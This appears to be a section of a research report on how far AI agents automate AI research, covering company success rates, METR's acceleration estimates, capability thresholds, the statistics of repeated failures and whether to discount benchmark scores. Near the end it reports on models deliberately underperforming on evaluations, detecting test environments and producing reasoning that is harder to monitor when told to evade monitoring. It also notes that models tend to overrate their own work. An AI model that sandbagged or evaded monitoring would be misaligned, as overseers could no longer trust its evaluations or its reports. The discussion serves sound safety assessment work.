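Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, describes a test by a team that included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. The team gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each of two conference submissions, along with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The system ran hundreds of experiments and detected its own fabrications, but the researchers who wrote the original submissions rated its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. It had settled on hypotheses too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work and reviewed its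 own work too leniently.

The judges knew the work was by AI, and they had already answered the same question themselves, so they may have been hard to please. Some of their objections would also matter less inside an AI company. Poor writing and formatting would get a conference paper rejected but wouldn't stop a better training method from working. But sticking to a bad hypothesis would waste computing time there too.

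### What the companies report about their own research

Records from inside the AI companies cover far more work than these experiments do. OpenAI's October success rate of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours includes only delegated tasks, and a task counts as a success only if nobody stepped in. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% in March to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, as the bookkeeper did in the earlier example.

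The average covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers still find agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

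In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. That may be starting to change. The researchers interviewed for the November figures complained about agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said OpenAI's Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

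Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is a share of all the work, weighted by how long it would take people, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 40% of their tasks, for instance, agents would complete about 18% of all the tasks.

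"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. This closely matches level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty AI research tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. A modest improvement could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time, which might explain part of the steep rise. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, and models have tended to overrate their own work.

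Cotra's forecast drew on METR's investigation at Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

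The 1.9 is a rate of improvement on well-defined tasks, so it may overstate the improvement on work that needs judgement. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

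### Ruling a capability in or out

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards each would require. The level of ability that triggers those safeguards is called a capability threshold. Under its own framework, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The released version refuses advanced security tasks, such as demonstrating that a weakness can be exploited, and OpenAI added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

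A few successes under realistic conditions are enough to show that an agent has a capability, but an agent that fails many times in a row may still have it. As with the 50 audited deliverables in the Remote Labor Index, 50 failures in 50 independent attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, an assessor would need to see about 28,000 consecutive failures.

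Nobody is likely to run that many trials of a difficult operation, but assessors can test an easier task that the dangerous one depends on. If well-equipped agents consistently fail the easier task, the dangerous one is probably out of reach. If the agents pass, assessors have one less reason to rule out the dangerous task, but they haven't shown that the agents can do the rest of it.

The costs of error are also reversed. A client who overestimates an agent pays for useless attempts and may rely on faulty work, while one who underestimates it merely goes on paying a person. A safety assessor who overestimates a model causes unnecessary precautions, and one who underestimates it may let a developer release something dangerous. Let π be the probability that the model has the capability, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards and L the loss from leaving out necessary ones. If the safeguards would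 prevent that loss, they are worth having when

π > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, a 1% chance is enough. A safety assessor should therefore want evidence that the agent can't do the job, whereas a client should want evidence that it can.

Overestimating dangerous capability still has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Repeated false alarms could also make staff and governments take the next warning less seriously.

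Outside evaluations don't always address a framework's thresholds directly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during its development. METR said it wasn't checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so somebody still has to decide what the evidence implies for those thresholds.

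### Should assessors discount benchmark scores?

There is a good case for discounting benchmark scores for abilities whose results a person has to judge. Maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed every test, and agents that improved measurable results did poorly when they had to run a research project. Epoch AI points out that the tasks behind METR's time horizons omit much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. An assessor who read such scores literally would conclude too early that AI could replace a research team.

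People who object to discounting say a low score may reflect poor elicitation, and METR gave the same caution about its own maintainer study. The system Kapoor's team tested left much of its time and computing budget unused, and some experts thought tighter control of the agent would fix part of the problem. Epoch's researchers couldn't repeat their Firefox result on Chrome, but they said better prompting or a stronger model might change that. METR had ten working days with Opus 5.5, while an attacker may have months to find the right prompt.

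A model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study that found recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something about the environment looks fake. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. Both findings make a low score weaker evidence that a dangerous ability is absent, though neither shows that a model has hidden one.

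How much to lower a benchmark score should depend on what makes the dangerous task succeed. If the output only has to work, there is little reason to lower the score for untidiness, though it may still be too high because the agent memorised answers or the test had no defenders. For long deceptions and open-ended research, a lowered score is a better estimate of what an agent can do alone. It would be risky to lower the score by the same amount when estimating what a skilled person could do with the agent's help, because that person can choose the direction, notice a wrong assumption and repair the last faulty part. An agent that meets 80% of the requirements but never produces an acceptable result by itself could save that person most of the work, so the share of requirements met may be a better warning of this kind of misuse than the acceptance rate.
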